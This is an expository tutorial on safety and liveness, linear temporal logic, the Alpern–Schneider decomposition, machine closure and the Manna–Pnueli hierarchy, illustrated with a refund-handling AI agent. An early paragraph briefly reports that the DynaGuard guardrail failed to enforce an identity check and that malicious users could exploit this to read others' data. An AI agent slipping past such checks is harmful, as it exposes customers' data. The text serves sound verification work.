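# Safety, liveness and the temporal property hierarchy for agent requirements

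## Runs, properties and the formulas used to state them

Safety and liveness are two kinds of requirement on how a system behaves over time. A safety requirement is that something never happens, such as the system entering a bad state. A liveness requirement is that something eventually happens, such as the system finishing its task. Computer scientists drew the distinction in the 1970s for concurrent programs, in which several processes run side by side, and later refined it into a hierarchy of classes. It now also matters for AI agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next action, such as looking up an order or paying out money. Many of the rules people write for these agents concern the order and timing of actions. Temporal logic is a formal language for such rules, and the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) calls it the dominant specification language in the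 verification of language-model agents.

Take a customer-service agent that handles refunds for an online shop. Six events can occur, one per step. A customer makes a *request* for money back. The agent can *authenticate* the customer, ask the customer to *confirm* the details, pay the *refund*, or *escalate* the case to a human colleague. If nothing happens, the step is *idle*. The shop has two requirements:

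- Never refund without authentication.
- Every request is eventually settled, by a refund or by an escalation.

A log containing only a request and then a refund is enough to show that the agent broke the authentication rule, because nothing it does afterwards can change the fact that it paid someone it had not identified. No finite log can show that the agent broke the rule that a request must eventually lead to a refund or an escalation. Even after a million idle steps, the agent may still escalate at the next step and so settle the request. Only an endless stretch without a refund or an escalation breaks the rule, and nobody can collect an endless log. An engineer might find the fault by reading the code and spotting a loop with no exit, but that is evidence about the program, not a record of its behaviour.

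*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) discusses a retail agent with a policy closely resembling the authentication rule. The agent must confirm the user's identity, by email or by name and postcode, before any task. The paper describes how the guardrail DynaGuard failed to enforce this order, and malicious users could exploit this failure to read other people's data.

### States, runs and properties

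A *state* is a snapshot of the system at one moment. Leslie Lamport (1980), in *"Sometime" is Sometimes "Not Never"*, defines it as an assignment of true or false to every basic statement about the system. A *run* is an infinite sequence of states, s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, that an agent and its environment produce together. To keep the refund agent example simple, each state records only the event of that step, so a run is a sequence of events. A *prefix* is a finite initial part of a run.

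Conversations end, of course, and it may seem odd to insist on infinite sequences. The usual remedy is a convention: Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, extend a finished run by repeating its last state forever. With events this needs a little care, because a conversation that stops at a refund should not turn into an infinity of refunds. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, allow dummy events as padding, and here the idle event can play that part. Every finished conversation closes with an idle step, and the idle step repeats:

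request, authenticate, refund, idle, idle, idle, …

Under this convention, a finished run either satisfies or violates each requirement. If the shop closes the session for good after "request, idle", the run continues with idle steps forever, so the agent has broken the settlement rule. A log downloaded halfway through a conversation may contain the same two entries, but it is a prefix with many possible continuations, some of which contain an escalation.

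A *property* is the set of runs that meet a requirement. The authentication rule is the set of runs in which no refund comes before the first authentication. Treating requirements as sets makes them easy to combine. A run meets two requirements if it lies in the intersection of their sets, and it breaks a requirement if it lies in the complement of that requirement's set.

### The temporal operators

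Nobody can list the members of such a set, so we need formulas to describe it. Amir Pnueli's *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (1977) adapted a logic of tenses to reasoning about programs, using the operators G and F. Manna and Pnueli's *Verification of Concurrent Programs* (1981) used four operators, always, sometime, next and until. The resulting language, *linear temporal logic*, is called "linear" because each formula is true or false along a single run. The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") keep their ordinary meanings. A run satisfies a formula if the formula is true at the run's first position.

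| Operator | True at position i when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p (always) | p holds at i and at every later position | G ¬refund: the agent never pays a refund |
| F p (eventually) | p holds at i or at some later position | F escalate: at some point the agent escalates |
| X p (next) | p holds at position i + 1 | G(request → X authenticate): authentication follows each request immediately |
| p U q (until) | q holds at some position j ≥ i, and p holds at every position from i up to, but not including, j | ¬refund U authenticate: the agent does authenticate, and pays nothing before that |
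| p W q (weak until) | p U q holds, or p holds at i and forever after | ¬refund W authenticate: the agent pays nothing unless it has authenticated first |
| O p (once) | p holds at i or at some earlier position | G(refund → O authenticate): every refund has an authentication behind it |

The present counts as part of the future here, as in Pnueli's system, so F p is true if p holds now.

The operator X ("next") refers only to the entry immediately after the current one. If the logging software inserts an idle entry between the request and the authentication, the example in the table becomes false, even though the agent has done nothing different. X therefore suits rules about a fixed sequence of steps, such as the requirement in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* that the output be verified directly after every tool call.

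The choice between U and W matters more for the refund agent. If no customer appears, the run is idle throughout. This run violates ¬refund U authenticate because authentication never happens, but it satisfies ¬refund W authenticate. The shop surely has no objection to such a run, so the authentication rule is the formula with W. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) uses the same form for "refund only after a policy check", writing it as (¬refund U check) ∨ G ¬refund, which is weak until written out in full. For this rule and three others, the paper constructs a violating sequence in which each call is legitimate on its own, so a guard that checks one call at a time misses all four. The paper notes that this is true by construction, so it doesn't measure how often such guards fail, but it does show why the rule has to be about runs rather than individual actions.

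With the past operator O ("once"), the authentication rule becomes G(refund → O authenticate), which requires an earlier authentication for every refund. This formula holds on exactly the same runs as ¬refund W authenticate. Pnueli's 1977 paper does not use past operators, and one can also avoid them by recording past events in the state. If the state contains a flag *authenticated* that switches on at the first authentication and stays on, the rule becomes G(refund → authenticated).

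To write the settlement rule, let *answer* abbreviate refund ∨ escalate. The rule is then

G(request → F answer),

a form known as a *response requirement*. The outer G is essential. Without it, request → F answer concerns only a request at the very first position of the run, and the agent could ignore all later customers. Replacing F by G inside the brackets gives another useful pattern: G(escalate → G ¬refund) means that after an escalation the agent never again pays a refund itself.

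Once the rules are formulas, one can see what they leave out. Consider the run

request, authenticate, refund, request, refund, idle, idle, …

This run satisfies the authentication rule as stated, since one authentication covers every later refund, even if the second request came from a different customer. A shop that wants a fresh check for each request must add the formula G(request → (¬refund W authenticate)), which this run violates at its second request. The response requirement has a similar gap. In "request, request, escalate, idle, …" a single escalation answers both requests, because the formula doesn't require a separate answer for each one. Neither gap is a defect of the logic, but both are easy to miss when the requirements are written in English.

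### Infinitely often, and from some point on

Two combinations of G and F come up constantly. GF p holds when, at every position, p still occurs now or later. This can only be so if p occurs infinitely often. FG p holds when there is some position from which p holds without interruption. Three runs show the difference:

- *request, escalate, idle, idle, idle, …* satisfies FG idle. It also satisfies GF idle, since FG p always implies GF p. It does not satisfy GF request.
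- *request, escalate, idle*, with these three steps repeating forever, satisfies GF idle and GF request. It does not satisfy FG idle, because another request always interrupts the quiet.
- *request, escalate, idle, request, escalate, idle, idle, request, escalate, idle, idle, idle, …*, with one more idle step in each round, still satisfies GF request. The gaps between requests grow without limit, and "infinitely often" puts no bound on them.

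Negating either GF p or FG p gives the other form, applied to ¬p. For example, if p does not occur infinitely often, then from some point on p never occurs, so ¬GF p is equivalent to FG ¬p. When p describes a single state, GF p and FG p can differ only on runs where the agent keeps working. On a finished run, the last state repeats forever, so both formulas are true if p holds in that state and false otherwise.

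### When an agent satisfies a property

So far the formulas have been true or false of single runs, but an agent can produce many runs, depending on what customers write and what the language model happens to generate. Under Manna and Pnueli's definition, a program has a property if *all* its runs belong to the set. A single run outside the set is therefore enough to refute the claim, and good runs observed in testing can't prove it, however many there are.

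Under this definition, an agent can fail both a requirement and its negation. An agent that pays refunds in some runs and not in others satisfies neither F refund nor G ¬refund. The definition is also strict for language models, which choose their words partly at random, so an agent may fail a requirement because of a bad run that is possible but very rare. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* remarks that safety becomes a matter of probability for such agents.

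Some sensible requirements, such as "the agent can always still escalate", cannot be expressed as a set of runs, because they concern the options open at each step and a run contains only the options taken. Suppose a property P did express this requirement. An agent that may either idle or escalate at every step meets the requirement, so all its runs are in P, including the one in which it idles forever. That is also the only run of a broken agent that can do nothing but idle, so the broken agent would satisfy P even though it can never escalate.

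Lamport's 1980 paper traces this to two theories of time. In linear time there is one actual future, and "sometime" means the same as "not never". In branching time there are many possible futures, so an event can be "not never" because it happens in one of them, even if it doesn't happen in others. Lamport prefers linear time for reasoning about concurrent programs, and defining properties as sets of runs belongs to that view. The practical difference is clearer in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977), which discusses a weaker notion of liveness from earlier work by Robert Keller. Keller's notion requires only that a waiting process always has a chance of getting its turn, even if it might in fact wait forever. Lamport grants that this is often adequate in practice, but warns that an unforeseen interaction could make the process wait much longer than seemed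 likely. Similarly, a customer whose case could reach a human at any moment might still wait indefinitely.

### Lamport's two kinds of property

The same 1977 paper introduced the names safety and liveness for two kinds of program property. It built on work by Robert Floyd, who ten years earlier had shown how to prove two things about a program that takes an input and computes an output. *Partial correctness* means that if the program starts with a proper input and stops, its output is right. *Termination* means that it does stop. *Total correctness* means both. A program that loops forever is partially correct because it never stops with a wrong answer.

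Termination, partial correctness and total correctness translate directly into temporal formulas. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, uses the example of a program that computes a binomial coefficient. Here *end* means "the program has reached its last line" and *right* means "the output variable holds the correct value". Termination is F end, partial correctness is G(end → right), and total correctness is F(end ∧ right). The last formula is equivalent to the conjunction of the other two because a halted program stays in its final state.

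Both of Floyd's notions had to become more general to apply to concurrent programs, because few multiprocess algorithms of the time were supposed to terminate, as Lamport (2024) recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. Pnueli made a similar observation about operating systems, for which halting is abnormal and correct behaviour means responding to every request. The same is true of a refund desk. Lamport's example was an algorithm that lets several processes share a resource. Its safety property is that two processes never use the resource at once, and its liveness property is that a process which asks for the resource eventually gets it. The names came from Petri nets, a graphical model of concurrent systems, where they have different meanings.

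In the 1977 wording, a safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. By 1980 Lamport had refined this to say that something *bad* never happens and something *good* eventually does. These slogans fit the refund agent reasonably well, since the bad thing is an unauthenticated refund and the good thing is an answer. But they don't specify what may count as a "thing", or whether every requirement must be of one kind or the other. Lamport gave a rigorous definition of safety in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider gave one of liveness in 1985.

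## Safety, liveness and the theorem that every property combines them

Alpern and Schneider replaced the talk of bad and good things with a question about prefixes: after this much of the run, is there still a continuation that meets the requirement? A prefix with no such continuation is a *bad prefix*. For a property P, the two definitions are:

- P is a *safety property* if every run outside P has a bad prefix.
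- P is a *liveness property* if there are no bad prefixes at all. Every finite prefix, however unpromising, has some continuation that brings the whole run into P.

The shop's authentication rule, ¬refund W authenticate, is a safety property because any run that breaks it has a bad prefix that ends at the first unauthenticated refund. The settlement rule, G(request → F answer), is a liveness property because one escalation followed by idle steps forever extends any prefix to a run that satisfies it.

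Each rule meets only one of the two definitions. The authentication rule is not a liveness property, because the one-event prefix "refund" is bad for it. The run "request, idle, idle, …" breaks the settlement rule but has no bad prefix, so the settlement rule is not a safety property.

By definition, the bad thing that a safety property rules out must happen at an identifiable point in the run, but the good thing that a liveness property requires need not. For example, if the agent must become idle infinitely often, the good thing is an infinite collection of events, so no single step completes it.

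Alpern and Schneider also argue that no definition of liveness could be more permissive than theirs. A more permissive definition would count some property with a bad prefix as liveness. But that property forbids the prefix, so the prefix is a bad thing and the property is at least partly about safety. They had no matching proof that every narrower definition leaves out something that should count as liveness, and they thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition captures an informal idea.

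Alpern and Schneider's definition of safety is slightly wider than Lamport's 1984 definition, which assumed that repeating a state never changes whether a run has the property. G(request → X authenticate) fails that assumption, because if the request state is repeated, authentication no longer immediately follows the first request. It is still a safety property under their definition.

### Runs as points in a space

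Alpern and Schneider used Gordon Plotkin's idea of treating runs as points in a space, where two runs are close if they agree for a long time. Manna and Pnueli define this closeness as a distance. If two runs first differ at position j, counting from 0, their distance is 2^-j, and a run has distance 0 from itself. For example, "request, authenticate, refund, idle, …" and "request, authenticate, escalate, idle, …" first differ at position 2, so their distance is ¼. Runs with different opening events are at distance 1, the maximum. Any other positive, decreasing function of j that tends to zero would also work.

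A sequence of runs *converges* to a run r, its *limit*, if the distances to r shrink to zero. In other words, the runs agree with r on longer and longer prefixes. Consider an agent that escalates later and later:

- r₁ = request, idle, escalate, idle, idle, …
- r₂ = request, idle, idle, escalate, idle, …
- r₃ = request, idle, idle, idle, escalate, …

The run rₖ first differs from "request, idle, idle, idle, …" at position k + 1, so the distance between the two runs is 2^-(k+1). This distance goes to zero as k grows, so the runs rₖ converge to "request, idle, idle, idle, …". That limit breaks the settlement rule even though every rₖ satisfies it.

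A set of runs is *closed* if it contains the limit of every converging sequence of its members. The safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the proof is short in both directions:

- Let P be a safety property and r a run outside it. Then r has a bad prefix, of length n, say. Every member of P differs from r somewhere in those n entries, so it is at distance 2^-(n−1) or more, and no sequence from P can converge to r.
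- Let P be closed and r a run with no bad prefix. For each n, the first n entries of r have a continuation in P. These continuations form a sequence that converges to r, so r is in P. Hence every run outside P has a bad prefix.

A set of runs is *dense* if every run has members of the set arbitrarily close to it, meaning that some member of the set shares each finite prefix of the run. This is also the definition of liveness, so the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

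Adding to P all the limits of its sequences gives the smallest closed set that contains P. This set, called the *safety closure* of P, consists of the runs that have no bad prefix for P. The safety closure of a liveness property is the set of all runs. The same topology also supports the finer Manna–Pnueli hierarchy through its Borel levels. Lamport's *A Science of Concurrent Programs* (2025) still includes this topological view in an appendix on behaviours as a metric space.

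### The decomposition

The theorem of the 1985 paper is that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. The proof constructs both parts:

- S is the safety closure of P.
- L is P together with every run that has a bad prefix for P.

S is a safety property by construction. L is a liveness property because every prefix has a continuation in L. If a prefix has a continuation in P, that continuation is also in L. If it has none, it is a bad prefix, so every run that begins with it is in L.

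It remains to show that the intersection of S and L is exactly P. Both sets contain P. Conversely, a run in S has no bad prefix, so it can be in L only if it is in P. The construction works because L includes every run with a bad prefix, which S then excludes.

Take the requirement "no refund until authenticated, and authentication happens", written ¬refund U authenticate. A prefix is bad if it contains a refund with no earlier authentication. The runs without a bad prefix are those that satisfy ¬refund W authenticate, so S is the authentication rule. For the liveness part, Manna and Pnueli use the obvious candidate, F authenticate. The conjunction is certainly right:

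¬refund U authenticate = (¬refund W authenticate) ∧ F authenticate.

But the recipe in the proof gives an L weaker than F authenticate. This L contains the runs that authenticate before any refund and the runs that refund before any authentication. These are all the runs in which either event occurs, so L is F(authenticate ∨ refund). The run "refund, idle, idle, …" satisfies this formula but violates F authenticate. Intersecting either version of L with S gives the same property, because S excludes every run on which they differ.

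Manolios and Trefler (2003), in *A Lattice-Theoretic Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, show that the recipe gives the strongest possible safety part, S, and the weakest possible second part, L. Suppose P is the intersection of some safety property S′ and any other set Z. Since S′ is closed and contains P, it also contains the safety closure S, so S is at least as strong as S′. Now take a run in Z. If it has a bad prefix, it is in L. If it has none, it is in S and hence in S′. Since it is in both Z and S′, it is in P, which is part of L. Z therefore lies inside L, so L is at least as weak as Z. Manolios and Trefler point out that this is useful in practice because safety is often easier to check automatically, so it helps to put as much of the requirement as possible into the safety part.

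### Both, one or neither

The set of all runs is the only property that is both a safety and a liveness property. If P is a safety property, every run outside P has a bad prefix. If P is also a liveness property, there are no bad prefixes, so no run is outside P. The introduction to Manna and Pnueli's paper also lists the empty set as both, but this is a slip that they avoid in their later discussion. The empty set is a safety property but not a liveness property, because no prefix has a continuation in it.

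Many properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. Manolios and Trefler use a set of test cases from Martin Rem, which can be adapted to the refund agent as follows.

| Property | Formula | Safety closure | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| No run is acceptable | false | the empty set | safety |
| The run opens with a request | request | itself | safety |
| The run opens with something else | ¬request | itself | safety |
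| The run opens with a request, and some other event follows at some point | request ∧ F ¬request | "the run opens with a request" | neither |
| There are finitely many requests | FG ¬request | all runs | liveness |
| There are infinitely many requests | GF request | all runs | liveness |
| Every run is acceptable | true | all runs | both |

The shop's complete specification, which requires both the authentication rule and the settlement rule, is also neither a safety property nor a liveness property. It is not a liveness property because it has bad prefixes, and it is not a safety property because a run in which a customer waits forever can violate it without having a bad prefix.

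In the table, "finitely many requests" and "infinitely many requests" are both liveness properties, but every run satisfies exactly one of them. So the intersection of two liveness properties is not always a liveness property. Alpern and Schneider report in a footnote that Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness for this reason. The union or intersection of two safety properties, however, is also a safety property.

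### Any property from two liveness properties

Alpern and Schneider also use this oddity to prove that *every* property is the intersection of two liveness properties, provided there are at least two states. Let D₁ be FG idle ("from some point on, only idle steps") and D₂ be FG escalate ("from some point on, only escalations"). Both are liveness properties, and no run is in both. For any property P, the sets P ∪ D₁ and P ∪ D₂ are also liveness properties, because adding runs to a liveness property can't create a bad prefix. A run in both sets but not in P would have to be in both D₁ and D₂, which is impossible, so the two sets intersect in exactly P.

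Apply this to the authentication rule, and the result looks absurd:

- (¬refund W authenticate) ∨ FG idle
- (¬refund W authenticate) ∨ FG escalate

Suppose the agent has just paid a stranger. It could still satisfy the first formula by going idle forever, or the second by escalating forever, but it can't do both. Neither formula alone can be refuted from a log, but together they are equivalent to the authentication rule, which can be refuted from a short one.

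Even if every clause of a specification P is a liveness property, a finite log may still be enough to refute P as a whole. We therefore learn very little about P from the fact that it can be split into parts in some way. The safety closure depends only on the set P, not on how P is written, so we can find out what finite evidence can refute by taking the closure of the whole specification.

### One ending for every prefix

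The definition of liveness allows a different continuation for each prefix. Alpern and Schneider also considered *uniform liveness*, which requires a single infinite continuation that works after every prefix. The settlement rule is uniformly live because appending "escalate, idle, idle, …" to any prefix satisfies it. The agent therefore has one fallback routine that it can follow without consulting the log.

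Alpern and Schneider's counterexample, adapted to the agent, is a liveness property that isn't uniform. It requires that if the run opens with a request, then from some point on the agent is always idle, and otherwise from some point on it is never idle. Every prefix has a continuation that satisfies the property, but no single continuation works for both cases. Manna and Pnueli give a different counterexample, which fails because its property is uniform. It uses two states, a and b, and requires the state that opens the run to appear twice in a row later, so the single continuation "a, a, b, b, …" works after every prefix.

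*Absolute liveness* is stricter still. A non-empty property has it if adding any finite prefix to any run in the property gives another run in the property. F escalate has it, but the settlement rule, "every request gets an answer", does not, because the run "idle, idle, …" satisfies the rule and the run "request, idle, idle, …" violates it. Alpern and Schneider rejected both notions as definitions of liveness. Defining liveness as absolute liveness would exclude the settlement rule.

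### Machine closure

People seldom write a specification by computing a safety closure. They write some safety rules and add some liveness rules, and the two may not fit together. Lamport gives an example in a reply on the mailing list for TLA+, his specification language. A variable x starts at 1 or 2 and doubles whenever it changes. The liveness requirement is that x eventually equals 17. Taken alone, this requirement has no bad prefixes, since any finite sequence of values could be followed by 17. But under the doubling rule x is always a power of two, so no prefix the safety part allows can be extended to a run that satisfies both parts.

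A pair (S, L), where S is a safety property, is *machine closed* if every prefix that S allows has a continuation that satisfies both S and L. *Machine Closure* (2020) gives "feasibility" as another name for this condition and compares violating it to painting oneself into a corner by taking only permitted steps.

The refund agent can get stuck in the same way. Suppose the shop adopts these two rules:

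- G(escalate → G ¬refund): after an escalation, the agent never pays a refund itself.
- G(request → F refund): every request eventually leads to a refund.

The first is a safety property and the second a liveness property. The prefix "request, escalate" breaks no safety rule, but the escalation rules out the refund, so the request can no longer be met. The same is true of "escalate, request", so after one escalation the specification can hold only if no customer ever asks again. Together, the two rules therefore exclude prefixes that the safety rule alone allows. If the shop accepts an escalation as an answer, this problem does not arise, because the agent can escalate after any permitted prefix. The original pair, the authentication rule and the settlement rule, is machine closed for the same reason.

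Machine closure guarantees that a good continuation exists, but not that the agent can bring it about. If the liveness part is F authenticate, a continuation with an authentication always exists in theory, but the customer may refuse to give a name, which would prevent the agent from reaching it.

Lamport was answering a question, posted as *Safety Liveness Decomposition and Machine Closure*, about whether the Alpern–Schneider split always yields a machine-closed pair. It does, because every prefix that the safety closure allows has, by definition, a continuation in P, and P is the intersection of the two parts. So one can always repair a pair that is not machine-closed by intersecting its parts and splitting the result again. For the doubling counter, this repair is valid but useless, because the intersection is empty and the new safety part forbids everything.

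The same reply explains how to avoid the problem when writing a specification. The writer states the safety part as an initial condition and a rule for permitted steps, then builds the liveness part only from *fairness conditions* on actions the step rule permits. Weak fairness requires an action to occur if it stays possible without interruption, and strong fairness requires it to occur if it becomes possible again and again. *The Existence of Refinement Mappings* (Abadi and Lamport, 1988) similarly uses a state machine for safety and a supplementary property for liveness.

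In another message to the list, Lamport says that specifications describing *how* a system works must be machine closed, but those describing *what* it should achieve need not be. The warning concerns specifications whose writers don't realise they aren't machine closed, because these are probably wrong. A list of rules for an agent that chooses one step at a time is close to a "how" specification, so a dead end there deserves attention.

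### Reading both parts off an automaton

The decomposition so far applies to infinite sets of infinite runs, which no computer can store. In *Recognizing safety and liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1987) carry it out on a *Büchi automaton*, a finite graph that reads a run one event at a time. The graph has a start node, arrows labelled with events, and a set of nodes marked *accepting*. The automaton accepts a run if some path from the start node follows the run's events and visits accepting nodes infinitely often. If a path reaches a node where no arrow matches the next event, the path ends and the automaton can't accept the run along it. Standard procedures translate temporal formulas into such automata.

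For ¬refund U authenticate two nodes suffice. The start node is *waiting*, and only *checked* is accepting.

| At node | on authenticate | on refund | on any other event |
|---|---|---|---|
| waiting | go to checked | no arrow | stay at waiting |
| checked | stay | stay | stay |

A run can fail here in two ways. It can reach a refund while the automaton is at *waiting*, which has no arrow for a refund, or it can leave the automaton at *waiting* forever and never visit an accepting node. A missing arrow corresponds to a bad thing happening, and a failure to keep visiting accepting nodes corresponds to a good thing that never happens.

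To get the safety part, we delete every node from which no infinite path keeps visiting accepting nodes, then mark all remaining nodes as accepting. Now only a missing arrow can cause rejection. In the example, *waiting* becomes accepting, so the automaton also accepts runs that wait forever, which gives ¬refund W authenticate. To get the liveness part, we keep the original accepting nodes, add a new accepting node with arrows to itself on every event, and send every missing arrow there. A refund at *waiting* now leads to acceptance, and the automaton rejects only the runs that stay at *waiting* forever. It accepts F(authenticate ∨ refund), the same weakest liveness part as before.

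Alpern and Schneider use total correctness as their example. Their construction splits it into partial correctness and termination, which confirms the division Floyd had made by hand.

The construction also gives tests for safety and liveness. Once the useless nodes are gone, the automaton describes a safety property exactly when marking all its nodes as accepting leaves the set of accepted runs unchanged. It describes a liveness property exactly when it accepts every run after that marking. An algorithm can decide both questions, so we can classify a rule without relying on its English wording.

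The recipe for the liveness part works as stated only for *deterministic* automata, which have a single start node and never offer two arrows for the same event. Some properties need a choice of arrows. For example, no deterministic Büchi automaton accepts exactly the runs of FG idle, because the automaton has to guess the moment after which the agent stays idle. For such properties, the 1987 paper adds a second automaton that runs alongside the original, tracks the set of nodes the original could be at, and accepts once that set is empty. The paper also links the safety part to proofs by invariants and the liveness part to proofs by ranking functions.

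### Smaller windows and branching futures

The decomposition requires few assumptions. Gumm, in *Another Glance at the Alpern-Schneider Characterization of Safety and Liveness*, derives it from an abstract condition that isn't specific to prefixes, then applies it to single steps. In this version, a safety property is one that can be defined by listing forbidden pairs of successive states. The counterpart of liveness is a *progress* property, in which every pair of successive states occurs in some run. Every property is again the intersection of a safety property and a progress property.

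Under this definition, the authentication rule becomes a progress property if runs consist of bare events. Any pair of events, including "request, refund", occurs in some run that authenticated earlier, so no pair is forbidden. If the state also carries the flag *authenticated*, a pair of states can show that a refund came without authentication, and the rule is a safety property again. Similarly, a guard that sees only the last two events cannot detect a violation unless it also keeps a record of whether authentication occurred.

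A 1994 survey left open whether Gumm's generalisation had any practical use. Manolios and Trefler found one in branching time, where a property is a set of trees and each tree contains all the futures open to the agent. There are two natural ways to cut a tree short: stopping every branch at some finite depth, or stopping at least one branch and letting others run forever. Each gives its own closure, and so its own definitions of safety and liveness. Properties closed under the finite-depth version are *universally safe*, meaning that nothing bad happens on any branch. Those closed under the other version are *existentially safe*, which guarantees at least one branch where nothing bad happens. A property is *universally live* if every tree cut at finite depth has an extension that satisfies it, and *existentially live* if the same holds for every tree with at least one branch cut. The closure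 behind the existential notions doesn't give a topology, so the original proof, which uses closed and dense sets, does not apply. Manolios and Trefler's proof needs only three facts about a closure: it contains the original set, closing twice adds nothing, and a larger set has a closure at least as large.

Three of the four ways to pair a kind of safety with a kind of liveness decompose every property. The exception is universally safe with existentially live, and the ordinary requirement that the agent eventually escalates on every branch is a counterexample. If we cut a tree at any finite depth, we can still add an escalation below every tip. No such cut rules out meeting the requirement, so the only universally safe property that contains it is the set of all trees. The safety part then contributes nothing, and the requirement would have to be existentially live by itself. It isn't, because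 if one branch has already run forever without an escalation, extending the tree elsewhere can't repair it.

Trees can also express "the agent can always still escalate", which no set of runs can. The newsletter *Computer Things* gives the example of a phone that its owner can always turn off, even if the owner never does. CTL, a logic for trees, has the quantifiers A ("on every branch") and E ("on some branch"), and the agent's requirement is written AG EF escalate. This requirement is universally live, because any tree cut at finite depth can be extended with an escalation below each tip. It isn't existentially live, because a branch that idles forever with no side branches permanently removes the option to escalate.

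## The six classes of the Manna–Pnueli hierarchy

The division into safety and liveness depends on a single question, whether a requirement has bad prefixes. It therefore puts these three requirements on the refund agent together:

- F escalate: the agent escalates at least once.
- GF idle: the agent is idle infinitely often.
- FG idle: from some point on, the agent is always idle.

F escalate, GF idle and FG idle are all liveness properties because none of them has a bad prefix. A log with one escalation is enough to show that a run satisfies F escalate, but no log can show that a run satisfies GF idle or FG idle, because the customer may send requests forever afterwards. GF idle and FG idle also differ from each other, as the earlier example runs showed.

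Manna and Pnueli keep the safety class as it is and divide the remaining properties by how often a good thing has to happen. They did this partly because people who specify a system by listing requirements tend to leave some out. The classes work as a checklist, since the writer can ask whether the system needs a requirement of each kind. Lichtenstein, Pnueli and Zuck had introduced the classification a few years earlier, in 1985, according to the history in Esparza, Rubio and Sickert (2023), *Efficient Normalization of Linear Temporal Logic*. It is also called the "safety–progress" classification, as in the title of Chang, Manna and Pnueli (1993), *The Safety-Progress Classification*.

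### Four operators on sets of logs

The construction starts from something anyone can check on a finite log. Let Φ be a set of non-empty finite sequences. Manna and Pnueli define four operators that turn Φ into a property of infinite runs:

- A(Φ) contains the runs whose prefixes are *all* in Φ.
- E(Φ) contains the runs with *at least one* prefix in Φ.
- R(Φ) contains the runs with *infinitely many* prefixes in Φ.
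- P(Φ) contains the runs with *all but finitely many* prefixes in Φ.

The letters R and P stand for "recurrently" and "persistently". To illustrate the operators on a single set, let Φ be the set of *settled* logs, those in which every request has a refund or an escalation somewhere after it. As before, *answer* abbreviates refund ∨ escalate.

- A(Φ) is G ¬request. A log that ends in a request is never settled, so all prefixes can be settled only if no request ever comes.
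- E(Φ) is request → F answer. If the run opens with anything other than a request, its one-event prefix is already settled. If it opens with a request, an answer has to come at some point.
- R(Φ) is the settlement rule, G(request → F answer). If every request gets an answer, then after any step there is a later moment when nothing is waiting. Conversely, if settled moments keep coming, no request can wait forever.
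- P(Φ) contains the runs with finitely many requests, all of them answered.

So the settlement rule is an "infinitely often" requirement, although its usual formula doesn't have GF at the front.

Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, turned the four operators into a specification language. They take a formula in a temporal logic for finite sequences and put a quantifier in front of it: ∀ (every prefix), ∃ (some prefix), ∀∃ (infinitely many prefixes) or ∃∀ (all but finitely many prefixes). The resulting logic can express exactly what linear temporal logic can. Its advantage is that building a controller from a specification mostly uses automata on finite sequences, which are much easier to make deterministic than Büchi automata.

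### The classes and their canonical formulas

A property is a *safety*, *guarantee*, *recurrence* or *persistence* property if it equals A(Φ), E(Φ), R(Φ) or P(Φ), respectively, for some set Φ. This definition of safety agrees with the one based on bad prefixes, with Φ as the set of prefixes that aren't bad. Boolean combinations of safety and guarantee properties form the *obligation* class, and those of recurrence and persistence properties form the *reactivity* class.

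Each class also has a canonical formula. A *past formula* uses only temporal operators that refer to the past, such as O ("once"), so its truth at a position depends only on the log up to that position. It therefore describes a set of logs, and applying A, E, R or P to that set corresponds to putting G, F, GF or FG, respectively, in front of the formula. In the table, p, q, pᵢ and qᵢ are past formulas, and ⋀ joins finitely many formulas by "and".

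| Class | Canonical formula | Example | A run that satisfies it | A run that violates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | G p | G(refund → O authenticate) | request, authenticate, refund, idle, idle, … | request, refund, idle, idle, … |
| Guarantee | F p | request → F answer | idle, request, idle, idle, … | request, idle, idle, … |
| Obligation | ⋀(G pᵢ ∨ F qᵢ) | F request → F(answer ∧ O request) | request, escalate, request, idle, idle, … | idle, request, idle, idle, … |
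| Recurrence | GF p | G(request → F answer) | request, escalate, and so on in alternation | request, escalate, request, idle, idle, … |
| Persistence | FG p | G(request → FG idle) | request, escalate, idle, idle, … | request, escalate, and so on in alternation |
| Reactivity | ⋀(GF pᵢ ∨ FG qᵢ) | GF request → GF answer | request, escalate, request, idle, idle, … | request, request, request, … |

Except in the safety row, the examples adapt Manna and Pnueli's list of possible meanings of "the system responds to requests." The guarantee version requires an answer only to a request made at the very start of the run. The obligation version requires one answer at some point after the first request, but does not require answers to later requests. The recurrence version requires an answer to every request. The persistence version requires a lasting condition, in this case permanent quiet after any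 request.

The reactivity version is more lenient than the settlement rule because it lets the agent ignore any finite number of requests. Manna and Pnueli warn against taking this too literally. No program can wait to find out whether the requests will go on forever, so a reasonable implementation has to make a real attempt to answer each one. The formula just doesn't limit how many requests may arrive before the agent must answer.

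Terminology varies: Manna's lecture slides call the recurrence class "response".

### Negation, "and" and "or"

A run is outside A(Φ) exactly when at least one of its prefixes is outside Φ. The complement of a safety property is therefore a guarantee property, and vice versa. For example, the negation of G ¬refund is F refund. A run does not have infinitely many prefixes in Φ exactly when all but finitely many of its prefixes are outside Φ, so negation exchanges recurrence and persistence. The obligation and reactivity classes are each closed under negation.

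All six classes are closed under "and" and "or", so combining two members of a class in either way gives another member. Some cases are immediate, such as G p ∧ G q, which is equivalent to G(p ∧ q). Similarly, GF p ∨ GF q is equivalent to GF(p ∨ q), because if infinitely many steps of a run satisfy p ∨ q, then infinitely many satisfy p or infinitely many satisfy q.

The formula G ¬refund ∨ G ¬escalate allows the agent to use refunds or escalations but never both in the same run. It is a safety property because it can be rewritten as G applied to a past formula, which says that the log so far contains either no refund or no escalation. The formula G(¬refund ∨ ¬escalate) is too weak, because no single step is both a refund and an escalation, so every run satisfies it.

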